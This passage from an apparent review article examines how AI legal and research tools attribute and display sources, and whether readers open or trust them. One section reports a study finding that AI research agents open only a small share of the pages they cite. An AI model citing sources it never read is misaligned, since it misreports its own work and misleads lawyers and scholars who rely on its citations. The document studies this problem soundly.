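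A re-ranker trained on influence scores could also learn to supply more of what the model relied on, even when that material was wrong. The researchers never removed more than two passages at once, so a rule that appeared in three passages could have received a low influence score.

### Text from the training data

The tests so far concern documents in the prompt. If a phrase came from the training data, its source is in a collection that may contain trillions of words, and most companies do not publish their training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, works with the institute's open OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in that data and shows the documents that contain them.

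A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model took them from the matched document. A phrase such as "written notice within 30 days" probably appears in thousands of documents, and the model could also have produced such ordinary wording without copying it. The absence of a match doesn't prove originality either, since a model can paraphrase a source closely without repeating a long stretch of it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes between whether a text was in the training data, whether the model can reproduce it, and whether a source supports the output.

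Influence functions address causation more directly by estimating how an output would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less. This avoids retraining the model without the document, and it can identify documents that share no wording with the output. But the estimates are approximate and take a lot of computation for large models. They also require access to the model and its training data, and a lawyer using a commercial product has neither.

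### Does influence matter to a lawyer or scholar?

To check a single sentence, a reader only needs to know whether the cited source supports it. A court wants to know whether the authority states the law. Lawyers often write an argument from memory and look for a case afterward, and nobody objects if the case supports the argument. Text can also be false even when its sources did shape it. In the example of the iPhone from 1967, the model used its sources as a citation implies, but its answer was wrong because the sources were wrong.

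Wallat and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a cited source to support the text in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and may be hard for a reader to judge. Knowing that a model worked from memory could also help predict errors. Suppose the legislature extends the tenant's deadline from 30 days to 60. A model that writes from memory may continue to write 30 and cite the amended statute, much as Qwen2.5-7B did with the Seljuk Empire. A careful reader would catch that error. But before the amendment, all the model's citations for the deadline would have passed a support check, and the check would not have shown that the model wasn't using the statute.

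Current methods can't reliably warn readers that an answer came from the model's memory rather than from the documents it was given. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's probabilities with and without the documents. Even on the model where it worked best, at most 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. The detector also needs probabilities that leading commercial models do not provide.

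Influence matters more for confidentiality and for the credit that scholars owe their sources. A law firm's system may search documents from several clients, and a confidential memo could shape a draft that cites only public cases. Checking the citations would not expose the problem, because they could all be sound. A removal test might, but the memo could have shaped the draft and still score low if another document in the prompt said the same thing. Comparing the draft with everything the system retrieved is a simpler way to find borrowed wording. Borrowed ideas are harder to find, and none of these experiments tested whether influence scores would help.

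If a tool accepts uploaded documents, a lawyer can use a small version of the test by Abbas and colleagues to check whether the tool is using a particular source. The lawyer changes the deadline in a copy of the statute from 30 days to 35, removes the original, and asks for the deadline again. If the answer is still 30 days, the tool is not taking the deadline from that copy.

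## Which source displays have been built, and do they help readers find errors?

The simplest displays list sources at the end of an answer. More detailed ones sort the evidence for and against each claim, and some tools show only original documents, with no generated text. Researchers have tested few of these designs on readers, and only one of the studies below measured whether readers answered correctly when the generated text was wrong.

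### Lists, numbers and previews

A reference list only names the documents. For the tenant sentence, it would show the statute and the judgment. A reader could confirm that both exist, but would have to work out which half of the sentence depends on which source. Libra, a legal AI product, ends an answer with a button that opens a panel with one card per source. Clicking the excerpt on a document's card opens the document at the right page, with the cited passage highlighted. The panel omits search results that the answer did not quote, which keeps it short but also hides any uncited passage that influenced the answer.

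A numbered link ties a source to particular words. *Edit & In-Document Citations* (2026), from the legal AI company Harvey, describes such links in the company's Microsoft Word add-in. Clicking a number jumps to the relevant passage of the open document. Suggested edits based on an older contract that the lawyer has uploaded are numbered too. These links are similar to the click-through link that P5 wanted in the interviews by Swoopes and colleagues. Harvey's main assistant has a separate panel for sources, and *Improved Sources Experience* (2025) describes a new search bar for the text of the cited material.

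LexisNexis offers a similar link. Varshney (2025), in *3 Ways the New “Source Link” Feature in LexisNexis Protégé Builds Trust*, describes a link that opens the exact supporting words in a document the user has uploaded. In the tenant example, such a link would take the reader to B's sentence, which includes the condition. But the reader may not click the link if the statement already looks sound.

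In GC AI, another legal product, readers can hover over a citation number to see the quoted text without leaving the chat, which takes less effort than clicking. Clicking the number opens the document with that text highlighted. In the tenant case, such a preview would help only if it was long enough to include the condition. Elicit, a research tool for scholars, puts numbers after the separate parts of a long answer, because a single quotation usually supports only a small part of it. Clicking a number shows the most relevant quotations for that claim. In its high-accuracy mode, Elicit also explains how it got from the quotations to the answer.

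With all these displays, the reader chooses what to check. In February 2026, Thomson Reuters launched Verify, a function in CoCounsel Legal. Colbert (2026), in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It*, explains that it lists every assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages. The tenant sentence would appear next to B whether or not the reader doubted it. CoCounsel also displays warnings from KeyCite, the company's service for tracking what later happened to a case or statute. If the legislature had proposed changing the 30-day deadline, a warning could alert the reader.

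Colbert also describes a "citation ledger" that confirms that the AI read each source it cites. That would rule out citations to documents the system never opened, but not misgrounded citations. All these product descriptions come from the companies that sell the tools. They explain what users can click on, but they are not evidence that clicking helps lawyers or scholars find more errors.

### Linked highlights, side by side

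In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) ran an early test of links between single phrases and their sources. Their display puts an AI-generated summary next to the full source. Pale blue marks the claims in the summary, and hovering over one turns both it and the matching source passage a deeper blue. The links also work in reverse, so a reader puzzled by a technical passage can hover over it to see the plain-language version. Holding down a key highlights every linked passage in the source, which also shows what the summary left out.

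The links come from three requests to GPT-4, each using the result of the one before:

1. Summarize the document briefly for a reader who is not an expert.
2. Split the summary into claims, as small as possible.
3. Find the passage in the source that matches each claim.

The model looks for the passages only after writing the summary, so the links are not evidence that the passages influenced it. Readers can spot an error when a claim has no link or when its link leads to a passage that contradicts it.

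Doctors specializing in clinical informatics checked 159 links for ten medical notes. They judged 129 (81%) completely correct and 12 wrong. The other 18 had slight differences in meaning, such as a link from "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both symptoms. Most of the wrong links resulted from errors in the summary. Some led to only one of two relevant sentences, which would be a serious fault in a legal document if the second sentence contained the exception.

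The researchers then recruited 21 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, to answer questions about medical notes. One did not finish. Each participant answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained genuine GPT-4 errors and four about notes whose summaries experts had checked. They had the links for half of the questions. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant selected all the right options and no others.

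When the summary contained errors, participants answered 5 of 40 questions correctly (12.5%) without the links and 28 of 40 (70%) with them. They took 2.9 minutes on average without the links and 1.8 with them. When experts had checked the summary, participants answered 75% of the questions correctly without the links and 90% with them. That difference was not statistically significant, though a larger study might well confirm it.

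Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. People who got seven out of eight answers wrong were about as confident as people who got most of them right, so readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a summary needs checking.

The gain from 12.5% to 70% is probably much larger than a lawyer would see in practice. The researchers wrote the questions so that a reader had to notice a disagreement between summary and source, which directed attention to the faulty claim in a way that a draft memo would not. This may also explain why the hover links in SymGen, the system that fills in values from data, did not help people catch planted errors, since those participants had to judge whole game summaries without a question to guide them. Errors were also less common in ordinary GPT-4 summaries of these notes. Medical residents reviewed 34 of them and found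 fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in another three.

Even with the links, participants got 30% of the answers wrong. Experts could remove the remaining errors by correcting the text before anyone relies on it, and the researchers tried that too. An expert took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a typical 150-word summary, its 300-word source and the links between them. At that rate, checking a 3,000-word legal memo would take three to eight hours, and its sources would probably be much longer than a medical note.

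At the end of the study, participants read their own medical notes with the links. Three tried every link, and one found an error in the original note. Two wanted help with passages missing from the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that links could discourage people from reading the whole source, and a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported.

For the tenant sentence, hovering over "a court may excuse late notice" would highlight all or part of B's sentence. If the highlight stopped too early, the condition would still be on the screen right after it, which is an advantage over a preview. But a reader who looked only at the highlighted text could miss the condition.

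### Counting the evidence for and against

Legal and scholarly claims often depend on several sources that do not fully agree. Kambhamettu and Head later designed a display for this situation with two other researchers. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, added it to OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from open-access papers. The reader can go as far as necessary through a series of steps:

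1. Click on a cited sentence to split it into separate claims.
2. Choose a claim to see bars that count the excerpts supporting and contradicting it. These come from all the sources in the answer, and not only the ones cited in that sentence.
3. Open the bars to read the excerpts, which have a different color for each type.
4. Open an excerpt in the original paper, with the passage highlighted and a generated explanation of how it relates to the claim.
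5. If the excerpt relies on another work, expand its citation to read excerpts from that work.

The last step would be useful in law, because judgments constantly rely on earlier judgments. If B had taken its rule on late notice from an older case, the reader could check whether that case imposed the same condition.

Fifteen participants, nearly all doctoral or medical students, tried the display. They had ten minutes to review the evidence for a claim, such as one about ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of people's ideas, and then rewrote the claim from memory to match the evidence. They did this once with the new display and once with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about documents and links to passages in them. The researchers loaded ChatDOC with the same papers. A doctoral student who knew the subject graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the writer had used.

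| What the grader rated | Attribution gradients | Chat with the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specific evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Specific description of the effect | 3.93 | 2.60 |
| Amount of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, and the gap in overall quality was larger than one standard deviation. One person assigned the grades, which covered only two claims, but the comparison was demanding because ChatDOC also gave participants links into the sources.

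The task resembled what a careful lawyer does with the tenant sentence, which needs qualifying more than correcting. The researchers did not test whether people notice errors unprompted, because they told participants which claim to examine. They also tested the display only as a whole, so the results do not show which steps helped.

A second result overstates the new display's advantage over the chatbot, ChatDOC. Participants had to say whether each of ten findings had appeared in their sources. They scored 51.3% after using the new display and 17.3% after using the chatbot. But the researchers had picked the findings from the new display's own list of excerpts, in order from the top. Someone who spent ten minutes with the chatbot could have read other, equally relevant passages and received no credit for them. The test also favored findings from papers that the answer cited directly, while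 the chatbot mixed these with a larger number of papers cited by those papers and did not mark the difference. "I don't recall" counted as wrong, and chatbot users chose it for 60% of the findings, compared with 39.3% for users of the new display. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say they designed the test mainly to check whether users of the new display remembered what they had read.

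The labels behind the bars were only partly reliable, even though the system used GPT-5.1 and the researchers looked up some sources by hand. A reviewer agreed with every "contradicting" label, but only 36.4% of the excerpts labeled as direct support reported original data or results, and another 40% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation. Scite, a search tool for scholars, similarly labels citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning a work. The University of Calgary (2025) warns its researchers that these labels are sometimes inaccurate.

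Correct labels could also mislead in the tenant case. The display would probably count B as support for "a court may excuse late notice", so the reader would see one excerpt in favor and none against. The reader would see the condition only after opening the excerpt. A legal version would need another label for sources that support a claim only under certain conditions. The researchers also suggest going beyond support and contradiction.

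### Tools that show only original text

Another approach is to help people read the sources themselves, without a generated text that could misstate them. The graying prototype that Swoopes and colleagues showed to legal professionals came from *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024). A language model shortens each sentence over several rounds, only by deleting words. The display keeps all the words but prints the deleted ones in gray, with the first deletions in the lightest shade. The darkest words still form grammatical sentences, so a reader can skim those and slow down to read the rest when something matters.

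Gu and colleagues tested the technique on 18 people with reading passages from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Participants scored higher than with plain text and finished about a minute sooner, in 8 minutes and 7 seconds on average. With a simpler version that grayed out the most frequent words, they scored lower than with plain text, so the benefit depends on which words are grayed out. The study measured comprehension. Participants always saw the original text, so they had no false statements to find.

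Applied to Source B, this technique could cause the problem it is supposed to avoid. The model could delete "only where the landlord already knew of the defect" and still leave a grammatical sentence, "Late notice may be excused." The prompt limits deletions to words that contribute little to the meaning, which should protect the condition, but the model might get this wrong. The reader would then see the rule in black and its condition in gray. That is still better than a summary without the condition, because the words remain on the page, but the risk justifies the legal professionals' fear of missing something important.

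*CorpusStudio* (Dang, Buschek and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that shows sentences from existing papers and generates no text itself. Its corpus held 478 papers from two conferences on human-computer interaction. A writer who is unsure how to continue presses the Tab key to see 25 sentences from similar sections of those papers, each with the sentence that came next. The tool colors words that recur across the examples. Hovering over a sentence shows the paper's title, the section and the neighboring sentences, and the title links to the full paper.

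Using the tool with a collection of landlord and tenant judgments, a lawyer who had written "A court may excuse late notice" could press Tab to see how courts have phrased the point. If many of the examples mentioned what the landlord knew, the lawyer would probably notice that the draft did not. The coloring might help by marking "landlord" and "knew" in one example after another. It would be less likely to mark "only" and "where", because the tool skips very common words, and standard lists of such words include both.

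But the 25 sentences are only similar to the draft; they aren't its sources and may not support it. One participant warned that related terms can appear in different contexts, so readers have to consider the context to avoid misinterpreting them. The study by Dang and colleagues doesn't show whether the tool reduces errors either. It examined how 16 participants, nearly all working on their own papers, used the examples and how they felt about their writing. Several used the tool to find papers to cite, which was not its main purpose.

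### Are chat windows unsuited to judges?

Most of the commercial displays above sit inside or beside a chat window. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that ordinary consumer chat products are deeply problematic for deciding cases. A chat window shows one answer from one model, which can anchor a person's thinking even if the answer is bad, and gives no sign that the model might have answered differently on another attempt. To compare answers, a user has to open many conversations and copy out the results. They also suspect, but have not tested, that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, when judges are least able to tell whether an answer is wrong.

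Their main example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 case that raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. He reported that both answers suggested it just might be, and he printed the conversations in an appendix to his separate opinion. The answers did not decide the case. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, from the family of models that replaced Bard, the question ten times each. Eight of the GPT-4 answers said yes and two leaned that way, while all ten Gemini answers leaned toward no.

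To do this, they used ChainForge, a free tool that Swoopes and Glassman helped develop. It sends one question to several models as many times as the user wants and saves the questions and answers in a file that others can open. In a later case, *U.S. v. Deleon*, Newsom had collected ten answers from each of three models to see whether they agreed on the meaning of "physically restrained". The researchers repeated this with software that gives similar sentences the same color, and found the same core definition in all 30 answers.

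These faults may not be inherent in chat. Newsom apparently gathered his 30 answers in *Deleon* through ordinary chat windows, so comparing answers that way is tedious but possible. Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like* describes a CoCounsel function that asks the lawyer clarifying questions, then delivers a report with linked citations and a log of the questions it explored and the sources it consulted. If that description is accurate, a judge could also have both a conversation and a record to check. This is a good answer to a general case against chat, but most of the criticism of consumer products still stands.

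The defender could add that ChainForge does not solve the problem in *Snell*. If two models disagree about what "landscaping" means, a judge with 20 answers still has no reason to prefer either model, and a neat display could make a doubtful method look rigorous. Nielsen and colleagues largely concede this, writing that better interfaces cannot fix a use of AI that is wrong in principle and that consistent answers may still be wrong.

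Suppose a judge asks a model the tenant question ten times to learn whether a court may excuse late notice. If three answers mention the landlord's knowledge, comparing all ten would expose the condition that the other seven omit. But if all ten omit it, the matching colors would make the incomplete rule look certain. Comparing answers is therefore no substitute for opening Source B, which would settle the matter in either case.

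None of this work tested judges with different interfaces. The closest evidence is from the study of attribution gradients. When its participants had a chatbot, they overwhelmingly skipped the citation links in the original answer and went straight to the chatbot's copies of the papers. They opened a median of two papers each. One felt that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement", while another found it really good for an overview. The participants were students reviewing scientific claims, and the chatbot was competing with a set of other features, so the results are weak evidence about chat in a courtroom. They do suggest that readers can leave most sources unopened even when a chatbot links to all of them.

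## Do people open the sources they are shown?

Most people don't open most of the sources they are shown. The best evidence comes from ordinary web search. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used software to record the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of the panel's Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results with links to its sources. People clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview.

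People also opened ordinary search results less often when an AI Overview appeared, on 8% of visits to pages with one and 15% of visits to pages without. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. Google does not show AI Overviews at random, so the study can't prove that they caused the differences.

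The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers counted a click only if it was the person's next step and led to one of the first three cited sources. They also collected the summaries in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and some would have changed by then. But even if the true figure were three times as high, people would have left the sources unopened on 97% of visits.

Chat systems seem to have the same problem. Ouyang and Narechania, who rated the references of nine systems, also watched 12 undergraduates use them. They gave the students a reason to check the references by asking them to judge each answer's accuracy, but did not mention the references. Hover and click rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with Qwen, whose references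 were rated least accurate.

Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and the products have changed since mid-2025. Students could also use general knowledge to judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. Mouse movements would not show whether a student read a source's name on the screen and decided it looked reliable.

### Can web users stand in for professionals?

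Web users' behavior is only a limited guide to how professionals behave. Someone looking up a store's opening hours has no reason to read past the answer and doesn't have to sign work based on it. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* that web searchers often want a direct answer, while users of academic search engines want documents. A lawyer looking for legal authority is more like the academic users.

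Schott and colleagues gave 30 people an academic search engine for the social sciences, with and without an AI summary of the top five results. Participants rarely expanded the summaries, and they clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available. The difference is too small to show much, but it is in the same direction as in the Google data.

Much larger records exist for Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 258,935 queries made between February and August 2025 by users who had agreed to share their data. One of Asta's tools writes a report with citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts and a link to the cited paper's page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. In a sample of about 10,000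 reports, users followed at least one of these links in 5.5% of the reports that an AI judge rated good and 3.9% of those it rated poor.

These rates understate how often researchers check sources, because a user can read the excerpts on the card without opening the paper. Users also learned to do this, and clicked on citations to see the evidence 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first.

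However, people don't always click a source to check the text. If they clicked mainly because they doubted it, the poor reports should have attracted more clicks than the good ones, but they attracted fewer. Haddad and colleagues treat a click on a paper as a sign that the user found something worthwhile. Users of the report tool who supplied a lot of context, often by pasting in part of a draft, had 47% higher odds of following a link than its other users, and their clicks may be closer to real checking.

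Researchers click more when they ask for papers instead of a written answer. Users followed a link from at least 15% of the lists produced by Asta's other tool, which finds papers. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025) reports 19,723 clicks on outbound links for 67,949 queries at another scholarly search service, or 29 per 100 queries. Several clicks could come from one query, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A written report seems to satisfy many people by itself. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) notes that over half the users of the report tool returned to earlier reports, and suggests that they refer to those reports in their ongoing work. A claim that nobody checked on the first visit could therefore end up in a paper later.

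No comparable logs for lawyers appear to be public, although the companies that sell legal research tools presumably have them. Swoopes and colleagues asked lawyers what they wanted but did not observe them using source links at work. LexisNexis (2025) says its link to source passages lets lawyers "validate conclusions and move forward confidently with just one click", but does not report how many lawyers use it. Court cases over unchecked citations show that some lawyers don't check, but not how common this is, because lawyers who catch the error before filing don't appear in these cases.

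In the Asta logs, queries about law in the paper-finding tool had about 25% higher odds of leading to a click. This is only a hint about law, since several other fields had nearly the same higher odds, and the people asking were probably scholars and students more often than practicing lawyers.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% of the writers reported checking the advice independently, and more than half of those had compared answers from several AI models, which doesn't require opening a source. Others may have checked without mentioning it. In 19.6% of the discussions, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice. These people lack a lawyer's training and access to legal databases, so their habits are a poor guide to what lawyers do.

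### The same sources in four layouts

The way a tool displays its sources affects how often people open them. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) recruited 372 people online to write a short essay on universal health care, social media regulation or heritable human gene editing. Participants used an AI assistant that searched the web and cited its sources. They had to ask it at least four questions, write at least 50 words and cite at least four different sources. Before starting, they watched a video on how to open and check sources.

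Each participant used one of four layouts. All of them gave the title, website and a short excerpt for each source, but they differed in visibility (whether these details were on the screen from the start) and accessibility (how close they were to the citation):

| Layout | Where the details appear | Visibility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | Low | Low |
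| Hover card | In a box that opens over the citation | Low | High |
| Footer | In a list below the answer | High | Low |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the citation | High | High |

He and Liu then counted how often participants opened a source to read it, and for how long:

| Layout | Reading sessions per person | Total reading time | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
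| Hover card | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Footer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 8.9 seconds |

The assistant gave each person about 26 citations, so participants left most of them unopened in every layout. They clicked through to the full text less than once per round of conversation.

The collapsible list hid source details most thoroughly but led to the most reading, probably because people had no quick preview and had to click on a citation to find out what the source was. People with hover cards could find out without clicking. On average, they each hovered over citations about 17 times and opened a source 1.2 times. Since they had to cite at least four sources, they must have cited most of them without opening them. A scholar who believes in reading what one cites would object, even if every excerpt supported the essay.

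He and Liu suggest that the footer supports longer, uninterrupted reading, but its average session length was significantly longer only than that of the hover card. The averages also seem to count people who opened nothing as zero. Dividing the total reading time by the number of sessions gives 15 to 20 seconds per session in all four layouts, which is enough time to read a short paragraph but not a judgment or a research paper.

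People would probably open even fewer sources if they weren't required to cite four. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 394 people were given the same topics and similar layouts, with no stated minimum number of sources. One group saw no sources. Participants clicked on sources an average of 0.85 times with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with hover cards. The later experiment also had the training video and an easier way to insert citations, so the requirement may not explain the whole increase in clicks. In both experiments, the collapsible list produced the most clicks and the hover card the fewest.

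### Writing, checking and thinking

In the 2026 experiment, He and Liu also recorded what people did after inserting a citation. With hover cards, people went straight back to writing 39% of the time, and this was the only layout where that step was among the six most common. With the footer and sidebar, they more often went on to look at sources (44% and 50% of the time). After writing, people's next action was to look at a source 52% of the time with the sidebar, compared with 32% with the collapsible list.

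He and Liu describe the hover card as supporting seamless verification. The data show that it interrupted writing less, which is an advantage in a drafting tool. But a person who hovers, inserts the citation and resumes writing may have checked the claim or only read the title.

Participants who used the footer inserted far fewer citations after the fourth round of conversation, perhaps because the earlier sources were now far up the page. Only about 39% of all participants continued past that round, so this result is based on a minority. A lawyer who spends an hour questioning an AI tool could easily have the same problem.

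To find out whether the layouts affected the quality of the essays, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, score them for critical thinking. It rated six skills, including combining several sources and judging the strength of evidence. The sidebar improved the scores only when the assistant supplied many citations. Compared with the collapsible list, the estimated effect on the overall score was:

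effect of the sidebar = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations

The negative main effect, −0.36, is the estimated effect for someone who received no citations, if the model counts citations from zero, as seems likely. Hardly anyone in the experiment received none. The effect becomes positive at about 18 citations, but the published figures are rounded, so the true point could be anywhere from 14 to 24. The average participant with a sidebar received about 27. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar divides people's attention when there are few sources and helps them keep track when there are many.

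The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers assigned the layouts at random but not the number of citations, which depended partly on how much each person asked. The essays averaged only about 125 words, which leaves little room to show critical thinking, and no person graded them. The scores also didn't measure whether participants noticed when a citation failed to support the assistant's answer. A sidebar may well help lawyers who handle dozens of authorities, but somebody would need to test it on their work.

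No layout significantly changed how much participants trusted the assistant or how transparent they found it. So a company that judged its layout by user ratings alone might miss a nearly fourfold difference in how often people open the sources.

### What checking costs

People have a good reason for not opening sources, which is that it takes a long time. Suppose that a lawyer receives a memo with 40 citations, and that checking one takes 90 seconds, including the time to open the document, find the passage, read it and return to the memo. The times are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a preview is so attractive:

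| Method | Time per citation | Time for 40 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Open the document | 90 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Read a preview | 15 seconds | 10 minutes |

If the tool took a few minutes to write the memo, an hour of checking could use up most of the time it saved. If two of the 40 citations are bad, the lawyer spends an average of 30 minutes for each error found. Opening the other 38 documents only confirms that the memo was right, so it is tempting to stop after the first ten good citations.

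Previews can make checking more worthwhile by reducing the time it takes. A lawyer who would never spend an hour checking the memo might spend ten minutes, and a quick look at all 40 sources could catch more errors than a careful reading of the first five. In the hover layout, people may click less partly because they got what they needed from the card, so fewer clicks are not necessarily a bad sign.

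A lawyer can also combine the two methods by previewing all 40 sources and then opening the eight that matter most to the argument, which would take 22 minutes. This works only if the lawyer chooses the right eight, and the choice should depend on the consequences of a wrong citation. An excerpt that seems to agree with the memo is a poor reason to skip the document.

### What a preview can hide

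In the tenant example, a lawyer might spend 15 seconds on a preview of Source B that cuts off the condition, and then move on. Opening the judgment would take 75 seconds longer and reveal the condition. A longer excerpt would include the condition in this case, but it would take longer to read and would not help if the condition were several paragraphs away.

Cards like those in He and Liu's experiments would also leave out details that lawyers need, such as who was speaking and whether a later court had overruled the decision. Adding these short details would save many clicks.

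*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often AI research agents open the pages they cite, using four sets of research questions. Depending on the questions, agents opened 9–19% of the links they cited with Luna, 16–30% with Sol, 1.1–3.5% with Sonnet 5 and 0.2–2.3% with Opus 5.5. Search tools usually return some of a page's text along with its address, so these models may have worked from those extracts. If the reader then checks only a preview, a condition on the claim could be in a paragraph that neither the model nor the reader has seen.

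## Do visible sources help people rely on AI text appropriately?

A citation can make an answer look well researched, so even people who never open the source may accept the answer more readily, whether or not it is right.

To study this, researchers measure trust or reliance. Trust is what people report, for example by rating an answer from 1 to 10. Reliance is what they do, such as submitting the AI's answer as their own. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so measuring it takes two rates:

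over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose that an AI tool gives a reader 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table shows invented results for a reader who sees no sources, sources that help, or sources that merely make every answer more convincing:

| | No sources | Helpful sources | Merely convincing sources |
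|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 9 | 18 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 45% | 90% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 85 | 80 |

The helpful sources improve both rates, but the reader accepts 83 answers instead of 86. A researcher who counted only acceptances would conclude that sources had made the reader slightly more cautious, and would miss most of the benefit.

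The merely convincing sources also lead to more correct decisions than no sources, because most of the answers are right. A reader who accepted every answer would make 80 correct decisions. For a lawyer, though, merely convincing sources are worse than none, since a false statement in a filing does more harm than some unnecessary research. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting ten right ones, the total harm is equivalent to rejecting 148 right answers without sources, 96 with helpful sources and 182 with merely convincing ones.

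### Trust in answers with bad citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people type in ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. The citations were links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer. For some participants, the researchers replaced them with irrelevant links from other people's questions.

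Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so a single citation seems to produce most of the effect.

The paper reports that trust rose even when the citations were random, but its figures support this only weakly. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore scored only 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so all the differences look more certain than they are.

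Participants could hover over a citation number to see the web address, which Ding and colleagues counted as checking. They checked about 10% of the answers that had citations, and those who checked reported less trust. This fits the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting somebody means not monitoring them. But the result is a correlation, so doubt may have led people to check, or a strange address may have made them doubtful. Seeing a random link did not noticeably lower people's trust in the answers that followed.

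A much larger experiment also found that links raise trust, though only slightly. For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral recruited 4,927 people who broadly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with reference links and another saw the same text without them. Links raised the trust score, an average of five ratings such as accuracy and completeness, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

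The researchers also replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. These answers scored 0.02 points lower, which was not a significant difference. Because they usually kept their other links, the result shows only that one bad link does not noticeably reduce trust, which is unsurprising if few people opened it. Li and Aral draw the broader conclusion that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

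An error that Google's system made on its own is better evidence. Asked how governments fight inflation, the system included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Showing the links significantly increased participants' trust in this answer, even though the link to that article could have alerted them to the mistake.

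*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Below the answer were source icons, an indication of the chatbot's confidence, both, or nothing.

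Source icons alone did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the answer was, compared with no indicator. They produced slightly more trust than a confidence percentage did, but not significantly more than no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference.

Before that, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62, although the researchers had assigned the markings regardless of whether the answers were right. The marking therefore affected people's judgment as much as whether the answer was right. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

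The study used screenshots, so participants could not open the sources. It therefore measured first impressions and could not show whether checking sources helps. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

To find out whether sources help people judge AI answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and whether people accept them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 US adults recruited online. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this.

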